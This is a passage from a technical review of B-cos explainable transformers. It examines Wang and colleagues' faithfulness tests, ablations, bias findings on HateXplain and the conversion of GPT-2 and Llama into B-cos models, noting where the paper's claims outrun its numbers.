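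Wang and colleagues cut each passage to the median length for its dataset and put the two passages in each pair in random order. They made 500 pairs each for AG News and IMDB, but only 269 for BERT on HateXplain. They used only passages that the conventional model classified correctly with at least 75% confidence after the cut. In the September 2025 revision, they tested B-cos BERT on the same pairs, which may put it at a slight disadvantage because it could misclassify some of the passages.

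The test works best when each passage contains evidence for only one class. A sports item rarely contains evidence for "science", but a positive film review may complain about the ending. A faithful map for "negative" should then assign some positive contribution to that complaint, which would lower its score. This probably explains why the best score is about 88 on AG News and only 71 on IMDB.

### Results for BERT

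The table gives the September results for comprehensiveness and SeqPG. Sequential integrated gradients applies integrated gradients to one word at a time. The Saloss row shows the best score in each column among the same six post-hoc methods, applied to a BERT trained with the Saloss penalty.

| Explanation | Comp., AG News | Comp., IMDB | Comp., HateXplain | SeqPG, AG News | SeqPG, IMDB | SeqPG, HateXplain |
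|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gradient times input | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 27.0 | 29.3 | 37.3 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 66.4 |
| DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 | 84.5 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 | 82.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| LIME | 45.0 | 51.5 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| Best method on Saloss BERT | 59.4 | 65.4 | 58.7 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
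| B-cos map | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

The B-cos map scores 12.1, 15.9 and 14.8 points higher on comprehensiveness than the best post-hoc method on conventional BERT, an average lead of about 14.3 points. Wang and colleagues report an average of 14.63, which matches the February version's results, so they apparently did not update it after lowering B for IMDB. On SeqPG, the average lead is only 4.3 points, most of it from HateXplain.

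Saloss BERT comes much closer to the B-cos map on comprehensiveness. The B-cos map beats Saloss's best explanation by 8.8 points on IMDB but by only 1.0 on HateXplain, so the claim that Saloss falls short by a large margin does not hold for HateXplain. But Saloss does badly on sufficiency for that dataset, where its best score is 13.2, compared with −4.9 for the B-cos map and 2.4 for conventional BERT's best explanation.

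Across three encoders, three datasets and three tests, the B-cos map has the best score in 23 of 27 comparisons. The exceptions are:

| Encoder and test | Best explanation | Its score | B-cos map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SeqPG on IMDB | Shapley sampling, conventional model | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa, SeqPG on AG News | DecompX, conventional model | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, SeqPG on IMDB | DecompX, Saloss model | 74.4 | 74.1 |
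| RoBERTa, comprehensiveness on HateXplain | Shapley sampling, Saloss model | 55.8 | 51.3 |

The two differences on IMDB are too small to mean much. With 20 epochs of extra pretraining, B-cos BERT also reaches 75.0 there, well above Shapley sampling. The other two exceptions are larger, and both involve RoBERTa.

RGFS-SA, the classifier that first selects the relevant words and learns from human annotations, does much worse on HateXplain, where its selections have a comprehensiveness of 36.1 and a sufficiency of 16.5. Evidently, the words people consider important are not always the ones this model's predictions depend on.

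### Comparing explanations of different models

Comprehensiveness depends on how the model's output changes when tokens are masked as well as on the map, as with the removal of pixels from images. Suppose two models have identical maps, in which one word contributes 3 to the score and the rest of the text contributes 1. The first model applies the sigmoid directly to the score, so masking the word lowers the predicted probability from 0.98 to 0.73. The second subtracts a fixed 2 from the score first, so the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.27. The maps are equally accurate, but the drops are 25 and 61 percentage points.

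The February version of the study also applied post-hoc methods to B-cos BERT, so we can check whether something similar happened. It used B = 1.5 on all three datasets. Each cell gives comprehensiveness on conventional BERT first, then on B-cos BERT.

| Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 24.4 / 33.5 | 26.8 / 32.9 | 27.6 / 39.3 |
| Gradient times input | 15.3 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 61.7 | 19.2 / 44.9 |
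| Sequential integrated gradients | 27.0 / 14.4 | 29.3 / 29.1 | 37.3 / 35.0 |
| Shapley sampling | 44.0 / 15.9 | 58.3 / 36.0 | 44.9 / 39.6 |
| LIME | 45.0 / 58.0 | 51.5 / 70.1 | 22.6 / 40.8 |
| B-cos map | – / 64.2 | – / 75.3 | – / 59.7 |

LIME's comprehensiveness is 13 to 19 points higher on B-cos BERT than on conventional BERT, and it is also higher on B-cos RoBERTa than on conventional RoBERTa for all three datasets. One possible reason is that B-cos BERT loses confidence more easily when words are masked. It is less likely that B-cos models are easier for LIME to explain, because LIME's SeqPG scores on the two BERT models differ by at most 1.5 points. If masking does lower B-cos BERT's confidence more, part of the 14.3-point lead comes from that effect and not from better maps.

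Comparing explanations of the same model removes this problem. On B-cos BERT, the B-cos map leads the best post-hoc method by 6.2 points on AG News, 5.3 on IMDB and 14.7 on HateXplain. The average lead of 8.7 points is still clear but well below 14.3. Its lead on SeqPG, however, grows to between 8.6 and 12.6 points.

The results on RoBERTa are less favourable to the B-cos map. On B-cos RoBERTa, Shapley sampling has a comprehensiveness of 51.5 on HateXplain, and the B-cos map has 51.3. On IMDB, sequential integrated gradients scores 74.7 and the B-cos map scores 75.2. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe their maps as consistently more faithful than post-hoc explanations of either model. This is true on SeqPG, where the B-cos map leads every post-hoc method on this model by at least 3.4 points, but the masking tests on two of the three datasets do not distinguish the methods.

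Comparisons on one model also have a weakness, because the post-hoc methods may not suit B-cos networks. Sequential integrated gradients scores only 19.6 on SeqPG for B-cos BERT on AG News, so it assigns most of the positive evidence to the wrong passage. Shapley sampling may do poorly on the same model for a similar reason, especially since the researchers used only 25 samples per text. DecompX, one of the strongest methods on conventional BERT, has no results on B-cos models.

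Sufficiency is even less informative here. On IMDB with B-cos BERT, gradient times input has a SeqPG score of 53.0, barely above chance, yet its sufficiency score of −2.4 is close to the B-cos map's −3.0. The model tends to stay confident when given only part of a review, so even a poor ranking scores well. Scoring a random ranking on each model would show how much any map adds, but the text classifier results do not include this baseline.

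The September revision replaced the post-hoc results on B-cos models with those on Saloss models. This adds a useful competitor, but all the remaining comparisons are between different networks.

### What the exponent adds

B-cos BERT differs from conventional BERT in several ways, so Wang and colleagues removed one change at a time and repeated the tests on HateXplain.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | SeqPG |
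|---|---|---|---|
| Full B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 59.7 | −4.9 | 77.6 |
| B = 1 | 57.2 | −2.6 | 70.2 |
| Softmax loss instead of binary cross-entropy | 49.2 | −7.9 | 79.2 |
| Biases and head activation restored | 52.2 | −3.8 | 74.3 |
| Gradient times input on the full model | 44.9 | −0.6 | 53.6 |
| W(x)x from conventional BERT | 44.9 | 2.8 | 70.2 |

The exponent accounts for all of the improvement in SeqPG but little of the improvement in comprehensiveness. Setting B = 1 lowers comprehensiveness by 2.5 points, little more than the variation between experiments. The B = 1 model scored 57.2 in this experiment, while one in the study's comparison of different exponents scored 55.1.

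Much of the improvement in comprehensiveness seems to come from the binary cross-entropy loss. With the softmax loss, comprehensiveness is 10.4 points lower, but sufficiency and SeqPG are slightly better. The researchers conclude that binary cross-entropy improves faithfulness in the masking tests, which is true of comprehensiveness but not of sufficiency. If softmax had made the maps much worse, SeqPG should have fallen too. The loss may instead change how sharply the predicted probability drops when words are missing, as in the example with the fixed offset.

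Restoring the biases and the activation function lowers comprehensiveness by 7.4 points and SeqPG by 3.3. The results of all three tests agree, as one would expect if the map omitted the part of the score that comes from constants in the network.

### Raising the alignment pressure

Another experiment varied B between 1 and 2.5 on HateXplain, averaging three runs for each value.

| B | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | SeqPG | Entropy |
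|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 55.1 | 69.8 | 3.09 |
| 1.25 | 79.2% | 59.0 | 77.3 | 2.79 |
| 1.5 | 78.1% | 59.6 | 77.8 | 2.58 |
| 1.75 | 77.4% | 59.2 | 77.7 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 54.4 | 76.8 | 2.28 |
| 2.25 | 70.4% | 35.8 | 76.7 | 1.98 |
| 2.5 | 73.6% | 27.1 | 77.3 | 1.89 |

Almost all the improvement in SeqPG comes between B = 1 and B = 1.25. The score then stays near 77, although Wang and colleagues say it declines at high B. Comprehensiveness peaks at B = 1.5 and then falls sharply. Raising B from 1.25 to 1.5 improves both scores by about half a point but lowers accuracy by 1.1 points, so 1.25 looks like an equally good choice for this dataset.

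The entropy in the last column is high when many tokens have similar contributions and low when a few tokens dominate. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 3.09 corresponds to 22 equally important tokens and 1.89 to about seven. Higher alignment pressure thus makes the maps sparser. In one AG News item about viruses and Microsoft, fewer words are coloured with each increase in B, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.5.

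Sparse maps are easier to read, but they can score poorly on comprehensiveness. The researchers suggest that when most contributions are close to zero, the order of those tokens is poorly calibrated. The comprehensiveness test masks up to 90% of the text and is sensitive to that order. By contrast, the localisation scores of B-cos image classifiers on CIFAR-10 kept rising with B.

The larger contributions of [CLS] and [SEP] at B = 2.5 suggest that the network may also have stopped depending on the words. The tests never mask [CLS], so any evidence the model takes from it remains even when 90% of the tokens are masked, and the model's confidence can't fall far. A low comprehensiveness score would then reflect the model's behaviour rather than an inaccurate map. SeqPG measures only where positive contributions fall, so it could miss this change.

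### Label frequency and identity words

About 60% of the posts in HateXplain are toxic, so a model that called every post toxic would be right about 60% of the time. At B = 2.5, B-cos BERT labels substantially more posts as toxic, and its accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, falls. Wang and colleagues did not see this bias on AG News or IMDB, where the classes are balanced.

They also looked at test posts containing the word "black". The percentages they report fit a group of 102 posts, which gives these counts:

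| Source of the label | Toxic | Posts out of 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 49.0% | 50 |
| Conventional BERT | 52.9% | 54 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1 | 59.8% | 61 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 56.9% | 58 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 2.5 | 73.5% | 75 |

The researchers conclude that conversion strengthens the model's reliance on such words, particularly when B is large. The evidence is clear only at B = 2.5. At B = 1.5, the model labels four more posts toxic than conventional BERT does, and at B = 1 it labels seven more, so the exponent can't be the only cause. The B = 2.5 model also labels more posts toxic in general. Isolating the effect of the word would require comparing these posts with similar posts that don't contain it.

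A single example provides more direct evidence. One post criticises Americans for believing that some ethnic groups are smarter than others. The annotators labelled it as not toxic, but all three B-cos models call it toxic, and their maps put most of the positive contribution on the word "blacks". Replacing that word with "whites" changes the predicted probability that the post is toxic as follows:

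| B | Original post | With "whites" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.9% | 53.9% |
| 1.5 | 92.5% | 8.9% |
| 2.5 | 99.7% | 6.8% |

At B = 1.5 and 2.5, replacing the word reversed the prediction, which confirmed that the map had correctly identified the word responsible. B-cos networks seem well suited to this kind of use, because a moderator could spot the problem in the map and then test it with one more run of the model. But the example also shows a drawback of stronger alignment pressure, since the model with the weakest pressure depended least on the word. The researchers left using maps to find and reduce such biases to future work.

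### What human raters preferred

Wang and colleagues also asked five people to rate explanations, because the tests above do not involve readers. They call this the first human study of B-cos explanations, although pathologists had already ranked B-cos vision transformers by their attention and post-hoc maps. The only stated requirement for the raters was proficiency in English.

The study used 50 random texts from AG News and 50 from HateXplain, choosing only texts for which the B-cos and conventional models made the same prediction. For each text, the raters saw the prediction and four maps in random order, one from the B-cos model and one from each of three post-hoc methods applied to conventional BERT. The maps marked words that counted for the prediction in green and words that counted against it in red. The raters gave each map two scores from 1 to 5, one for how easily they could understand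 the model's reasoning and one for how well it matched the reasoning a person would use.

The B-cos maps received higher ratings than all three competitors on both scales. All six comparisons were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.0083, the usual 0.05 divided by six to allow for the number of tests.

The instructions reserved the highest understanding score for maps that highlight only the most relevant words. This rule favors sparse maps, whether or not they are faithful. The markers at the start and end of each text appeared as "##", so a map that correctly showed the model relying on a marker would have looked useless. In one published example, Shapley sampling gave the [SEP] marker the highest contribution of any token.

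The texts were also short, with fewer than 40 tokens for AG News and 25 for HateXplain, and the study included no film reviews. A long review, in which dozens of words have small contributions, is a harder test of whether people can read a contribution map.

Ratings also don't measure whether a map helps its reader make better decisions. The model misclassified four of the news items and ten of the posts in the sample, and the raters had to judge how well each map supported the prediction even when the prediction was wrong. A more useful experiment would be to hide the correct label and ask people whether to trust the prediction. If B-cos maps helped them catch more of those 14 mistakes, the maps would have a practical benefit.

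### Words that seem to have the wrong sign

Two maps that Wang and colleagues published as failures show how hard it is to judge a map by eye. In a post that the model correctly labels as not toxic, the username placeholder "[user]" has a high contribution. The researchers think the model learned this from a recurring pattern in the data. In another post with the same label, a racial slur counts as evidence that the post is not toxic.

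The researchers describe the slur as an example of the model or the map getting a word's polarity wrong. The post uses the word casually, and the model may have learned that this spelling often appears in harmless posts. In that case the map is faithful, and a moderator should worry about the model. Or the slur's direct contribution may push towards "harmless" while its influence on other parts of the network pushes towards "toxic", in which case the map would mislead. Replacing the slur with a neutral word would help decide between these explanations. If the model became less confident that the post was harmless, the map had the right sign.

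Phrases cause a similar difficulty, because the total for "not good" usually has the expected sign but the scores of the two words vary from text to text. Suppose "not" contributes −0.9 and "good" contributes 0.4 to the score for "positive" in one review, while in another they contribute −0.2 and −0.3. The phrase contributes −0.5 in both, but a reader who looks at single words would conclude that "good" helped in one review and hurt in the other.

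Because contributions add up, a program can display one total for the whole phrase. This makes the map more stable, but somebody has to decide where phrases begin and end, and the total still leaves out the part of the effect of "not" that passes through the attention weights. The three automatic tests reveal little about this problem because the masking tests use only the order of the tokens, and SeqPG adds up positive contributions over a whole passage.

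Some explanation methods score interactions between words or longer spans instead of single tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares such methods with token-level ones and adjusts the number of top-ranked items so that each method masks the same number of tokens. Without that adjustment, spans would have an unfair advantage because masking them removes more of the text. Comparing single-token scores with phrase totals from B-cos maps in the same way would show whether grouping words improves faithfulness or only makes the map easier to read.

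### The cost of an explanation

B-cos maps are clearly faster to compute. The table extends the earlier timings to all the methods tested, and its last column gives the corresponding times for 100,000 film reviews.

| Explanation | Seconds per review | Memory | Time for 100,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | 0.08 | 2.8 GB | 2.2 hours |
| DecompX | 0.76 | 48.4 GB | 21 hours |
| LIME | 6.82 | 22.0 GB | 8 days |
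| Shapley sampling | 37.22 | 22.0 GB | 43 days |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 67.46 | 29.1 GB | 78 days |

The B-cos time does not include training, but a conventional classifier also needs fine-tuning. Seven seconds for LIME is hardly a problem for a single disputed prediction, and a developer could keep the more accurate conventional model. The speed difference matters for explaining every prediction or searching a large dataset for patterns. For example, a developer could compute maps for every post in a moderation system, add up each word's contributions, and look for names of ethnic groups among the strongest evidence for "toxic".

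## B-cos GPT-2 and Llama

In the September 2025 revision of their study, Wang and colleagues converted two language models into B-cos models, which they call a first exploration: GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, and Llama-3.2-1B, a 2024 Meta model with about a billion weights. A text classifier chooses among a few labels, while a language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. GPT-2 small produces about 50,000 scores at each step.

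### Changes to the recipe

The researchers converted the transformer blocks as they had for the classifiers, but used a lower alignment pressure (B = 1.1) because natural language is complex to model.

The output layer stays conventional. In both models it shares its weights with the embedding table. The model looks up a token's vector when the token appears in the input, and multiplies the same vector by the final hidden state to score the token as the next word. Any change to the layer for scoring would therefore also affect the lookup. The layer has no bias, so the contributions remain complete.

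Because the vectors in the output layer have no fixed length, Wang and colleagues reason that training could keep lowering binary cross-entropy by making them longer. They therefore used softmax cross-entropy, which a high score alone does not lower. With this loss and B = 1.1, training pushes the language models to align their weights with their inputs much less strongly than it pushes the classifiers.

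Both models then trained once through part of OpenWebText, an open re-creation of the web pages behind GPT-2's own training data.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 500,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sentences per training step | 16 | 128 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 512 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 31,250 | 31,250 |

The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, 25 times the rate for the film review classifier, so this was a substantial retraining.

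### Why this word and not that one

The score of a single next word is hard to explain usefully. After "Katherine can't help", the word "help" raises the score of "herself", but also those of "himself" and "themselves". A contrastive explanation shows why the model gives one word, the target, a higher score than another, the foil.

If yₜ and y_f are the scores of the target and the foil, the softmax gives

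log(pₜ/p_f) = yₜ − y_f,

because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels. A backward pass from yₜ − y_f therefore splits the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities among the input tokens. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

| Word | Contribution to "herself" | Contribution to "himself" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| can't | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
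| help | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

In the map for "herself" alone, "help" ranks first. In the contrastive map, nearly all the attribution goes to "Katherine", and the total of 2.5 means that "herself" is about 12 times as probable as "himself". Contrastive maps also suit the softmax loss, which depends only on the differences between scores.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on conventional GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. These agreed better with known grammatical evidence than ordinary explanations, which sometimes did no better than a random ranking. The advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

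Wang and colleagues took test sentences from two sources. One was BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs in which a one-word difference makes one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They used nine of its sets, which cover pronouns, determiners and a few other kinds of agreement. In "Raymond is selling this", the target is "sketch", the foil is "sketches" and the evidence is "this".

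The other source tests indirect object identification. One example reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The target is "Juana", the foil is "Kristi", and the evidence is the earlier mention of Juana.

### Agreement with the known evidence

The researchers ranked the tokens in each map by contribution and scored the map as one divided by the rank of the evidence, so a perfect score is 1. If the evidence ranks first in one sentence, second in another and fourth in a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58.

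A random ranking scores well above zero because many BLiMP prompts are only a few words long. With three tokens, one of which is the evidence, it scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61 on average.

The table shows the average over the nine BLiMP sets and the result for indirect objects. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how the prediction changes. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of a token's gradients. Logit and ALTI-Logit, two methods from Ferrando and colleagues, trace the scores back through the layers of a conventional model.

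| Explanation | GPT-2, BLiMP | GPT-2, indirect objects | Llama, BLiMP | Llama, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.513 | 0.236 | 0.513 | 0.233 |
| Gradient norm | 0.547 | 0.860 | 0.550 | 0.364 |
| Gradient times input | 0.475 | 0.111 | 0.530 | 0.103 |
| Occlusion | 0.634 | 0.852 | 0.620 | 0.477 |
| Logit | 0.731 | 1.0 | – | – |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.739 | 1.0 | – | – |
| B-cos map | 0.756 | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.991 |

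The B-cos maps have the best average on BLiMP for both models, but for GPT-2 they lead ALTI-Logit by only 0.017. They rank first on just two of the nine sets for GPT-2 and four for Llama. ALTI-Logit does better on pronouns, for example, while the B-cos maps do better on simple pairs like "this sketch".

On the indirect object test, three methods reach a perfect score for GPT-2, so the test can't separate them. The large lead on Llama is over weaker methods. Wang and colleagues copied the Logit and ALTI-Logit results from Ferrando and colleagues, whose study does not support Llama models. It is therefore unknown whether these two methods, the strongest alternatives, would also score close to 1 on Llama.

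Mean reciprocal rank can mislead because it measures a map's agreement with grammar rather than with the network. In one BLiMP set, the target after "Even Suzanne has" is "really" and the foil is "ever". The B-cos map for GPT-2 scores 0.457 on this set, below the chance level of 0.612, and Logit and ALTI-Logit also score below chance. But "ever" is wrong here mainly because the sentence lacks a word such as "only" that would allow it, and a map can only score words that are present. B-cos GPT-2 also gives the target only 0.0002 more probability than the foil, so it may hardly use the evidence at all, in which case a faithful map should score badly.

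A perfect score on indirect objects also doesn't mean that the map explains the choice. The answer depends on who gives the mango, so replacing "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana gave it to" changes the right answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". If an attention head copies whichever name it attends to, and the repeated name only steers the head towards the other one, the map would get a perfect score for crediting the earlier "Juana". But it would give the repeated "Kristi" no credit for its effect on attention, even though that effect determined the answer.

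### How well the converted models predict text

Perplexity is the usual measure of a language model. It equals e^H, where H is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* works through this relationship using GPT-2. A model that always gives equal probability to 20 possible tokens has a perplexity of 20.

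Wang and colleagues report perplexity on 10,000 held-out OpenWebText sentences. They also report the average probability of the target minus that of the foil.

| Model | Gap, BLiMP | Gap, indirect objects | Reported perplexity | e to that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0055 | 0.3351 | 3.10 | 22.2 |
| B-cos GPT-2 | 0.0059 | 0.3265 | 3.04 | 20.9 |
| Llama | 0.0058 | 0.4652 | 2.51 | 12.3 |
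| B-cos Llama | 0.0065 | 0.5021 | 2.64 | 14.0 |

The reported perplexities are almost certainly losses, although the September revision labels the column as perplexity. A perplexity of 3 would mean that GPT-2 small narrows the next token in ordinary web text to about three options on average, which is far too good for this model. A loss of about 3.1 is normal for it.

The size of the gap depends on whether the reported figures are perplexities or losses. If they are perplexities, B-cos Llama's 2.64 is 5% higher than the original's 2.51. If they are losses, B-cos Llama's perplexity is 14% higher than the original's, and B-cos GPT-2's is 6% lower. Calling the results "comparable" is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Llama.

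Even these figures may make the converted models look better than they should. The paper calls the conventional models "vanilla" and describes no further training for them, while the B-cos versions trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of sentences from the corpus that also supplied the test text. This probably matters more for Llama, because GPT-2's original training data already resembled OpenWebText. A fair comparison would train the conventional models on the same sentences, much as Baroni and colleagues did when they removed layer normalisation from GPT-2. Without that control, we can't tell how much the conversion itself worsens performance. B-cos Llama's loss is higher even with the extra training, so the increase due to conversion could well exceed 14%.

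The probability gaps provide little information. On BLiMP they are tiny because both words are usually unlikely continuations, and the two pronoun sets dominate the average. B-cos GPT-2's gap is larger than the original's on four sets, smaller on four and the same on one. Counting how often each model prefers the grammatical word would be more informative.

### Llama already has an exact map

Converting GPT-2 removes its biases, which makes its contribution maps complete. Llama does not need converting for this purpose, because its linear layers have no biases and its RMS normalisation and rotary positions add no constants. For any given text, conventional Llama's output is therefore already a matrix times the input embeddings.

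Golden (2025) measured more precisely how well such matrices reproduce the output in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the published version of the study of frozen Jacobians described earlier. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, compared with about 10⁻³ at 16 bits and 10⁻⁶ at 32 bits in the first version. Because the error shrinks this way as arithmetic precision increases, it comes from rounding rather than from anything missing in the matrices.

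For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden used singular value decomposition to split each token's matrix into its strongest input and output directions. A few directions accounted for most of each matrix. The output directions matched possible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions matched words from the prompt, including "bridge" and "Marin", but also some words with no clear connection to the prompt.

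Computing the full matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds with a three-billion-weight Llama. Each matrix has 3,072 rows, one for each entry in the model's output vector. A contribution map for one word, or for a contrast between two words, takes much less computation because it needs only a single combined row and one backward pass.

### The choice inside a gated MLP

Exactness still leaves a choice, as it did for the product x₁x₂ earlier, because Llama's MLPs multiply two functions of the input. BERT and GPT-2 pass one linear layer through GELU, whose gate is the obvious part to freeze. Llama uses SwiGLU:

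SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Gx) × (Zx),

where G and Z are weight matrices, × multiplies matching entries, and Swish(a) = a · sigmoid(a). Written out, each entry is

(Gx) · sigmoid(Gx) · (Zx).

This expression has two linear factors, Gx and Zx. Either can serve as the input, with the rest as its weight. Golden froze Swish(Gx) and kept Zx as the input. Freezing sigmoid(Gx) and Zx and keeping Gx as the input would give the same output.

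Suppose attention has brought information from two words into one position, so that Gx is 2 and comes entirely from "not", while Zx is 3 and comes entirely from "good". Swish(2) is 1.76, so the unit outputs 1.76 × 3 = 5.28.

| What the program freezes | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(Gx) | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| sigmoid(Gx) and Zx | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Average of the two maps | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
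| sigmoid(Gx) only | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

The first three rows are complete but differ on which word mattered. The last row counts the product twice, apart from rounding. Comparing each row's sum with the score would catch this mistake, but it can't show which of the other three to choose.

The choice remains with B-cos layers, because replacing G and Z with B-cos transforms adds cosine factors but the unit still multiplies two functions of x. Wang and colleagues show how attention and GELU fit the dynamic linear form but do not discuss gated MLPs, so it is unclear from the paper which factor is credited in their Llama maps. Computing the BLiMP scores both ways would show how much the 0.697 depends on this choice.

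### What B-cos training adds

For Llama, the benefit of B-cos training must come from better alignment, not completeness. The natural test is to compare W(x)x from the conventional model with the B-cos map on the same sentences. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for BERT but report none for Llama.

They did test gradient times input, but it is a poor substitute because the rise from 0.530 for this method to 0.697 for the B-cos map reflects both the switch from the gradient to the frozen matrix and the switch from the original network to the retrained one.

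With so little alignment pressure, B-cos training may well contribute less than it did in BERT. On GPT-2, Logit and ALTI-Logit come close to the B-cos map without retraining the model. If a frozen matrix from conventional Llama came as close to 0.697, the B-cos version would have little advantage on this test to justify its higher loss. If the frozen matrix scored clearly lower, that would be good evidence that even weak alignment pressure makes a language model's maps more useful.

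### Larger models and multi-step reasoning

B-cos Llama-3.2-1B appears to be the largest B-cos language model so far. The B-cos studies of 2026 covered other kinds of models, such as graph networks (Groß and colleagues) and image encoders (Maser and colleagues). Researchers have computed exact maps for much larger conventional decoders, including a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights in the first version of Golden's study.

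The two conversions suggest that scaling up could require a lot of training. Converting Llama took eight times as many sentences as converting GPT-2, and the result still had a higher loss than the original Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for more efficient conversions or building B-cos layers into a model's original training. The second option would avoid repairing a converted network, but developers would have to commit to the design before knowing its drawbacks in a large model.

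Besides size, Wang and colleagues list multi-step reasoning among the limits of their method. Given the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the", a model that continues with "euro" may first identify the country as France. A contribution map can credit "currency" and "Eiffel" but not France, because it multiplies the matrices of all the layers together and scores only the input tokens. Splitting the product at an intermediate layer might reveal this step. Golden examines single layers in this way to see how predictions form.

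When a model writes out its reasoning, the intermediate steps become tokens, but the explanation is spread across several maps. Suppose the model has written "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 =" and continues with "7". The map for "7" might show contributions from "12" and "5". To trace "12" back to "3" and "4", a reader needs another map, computed for the step where the model wrote "12".

The two maps can't be multiplied into one exact map, because between them the model chose a single token from its scores and looked up that token's embedding, which is the same whether "12" scored slightly or far above the other tokens. A question of 100 tokens and an answer of 1,000 give 1,000 maps with about 600,000 contributions. Even if every contribution is exact, none shows which operation turned "12" and "5" into "7". Changing the "5" to a "6" and checking whether the answer becomes "6" would test more directly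 whether the model is subtracting.
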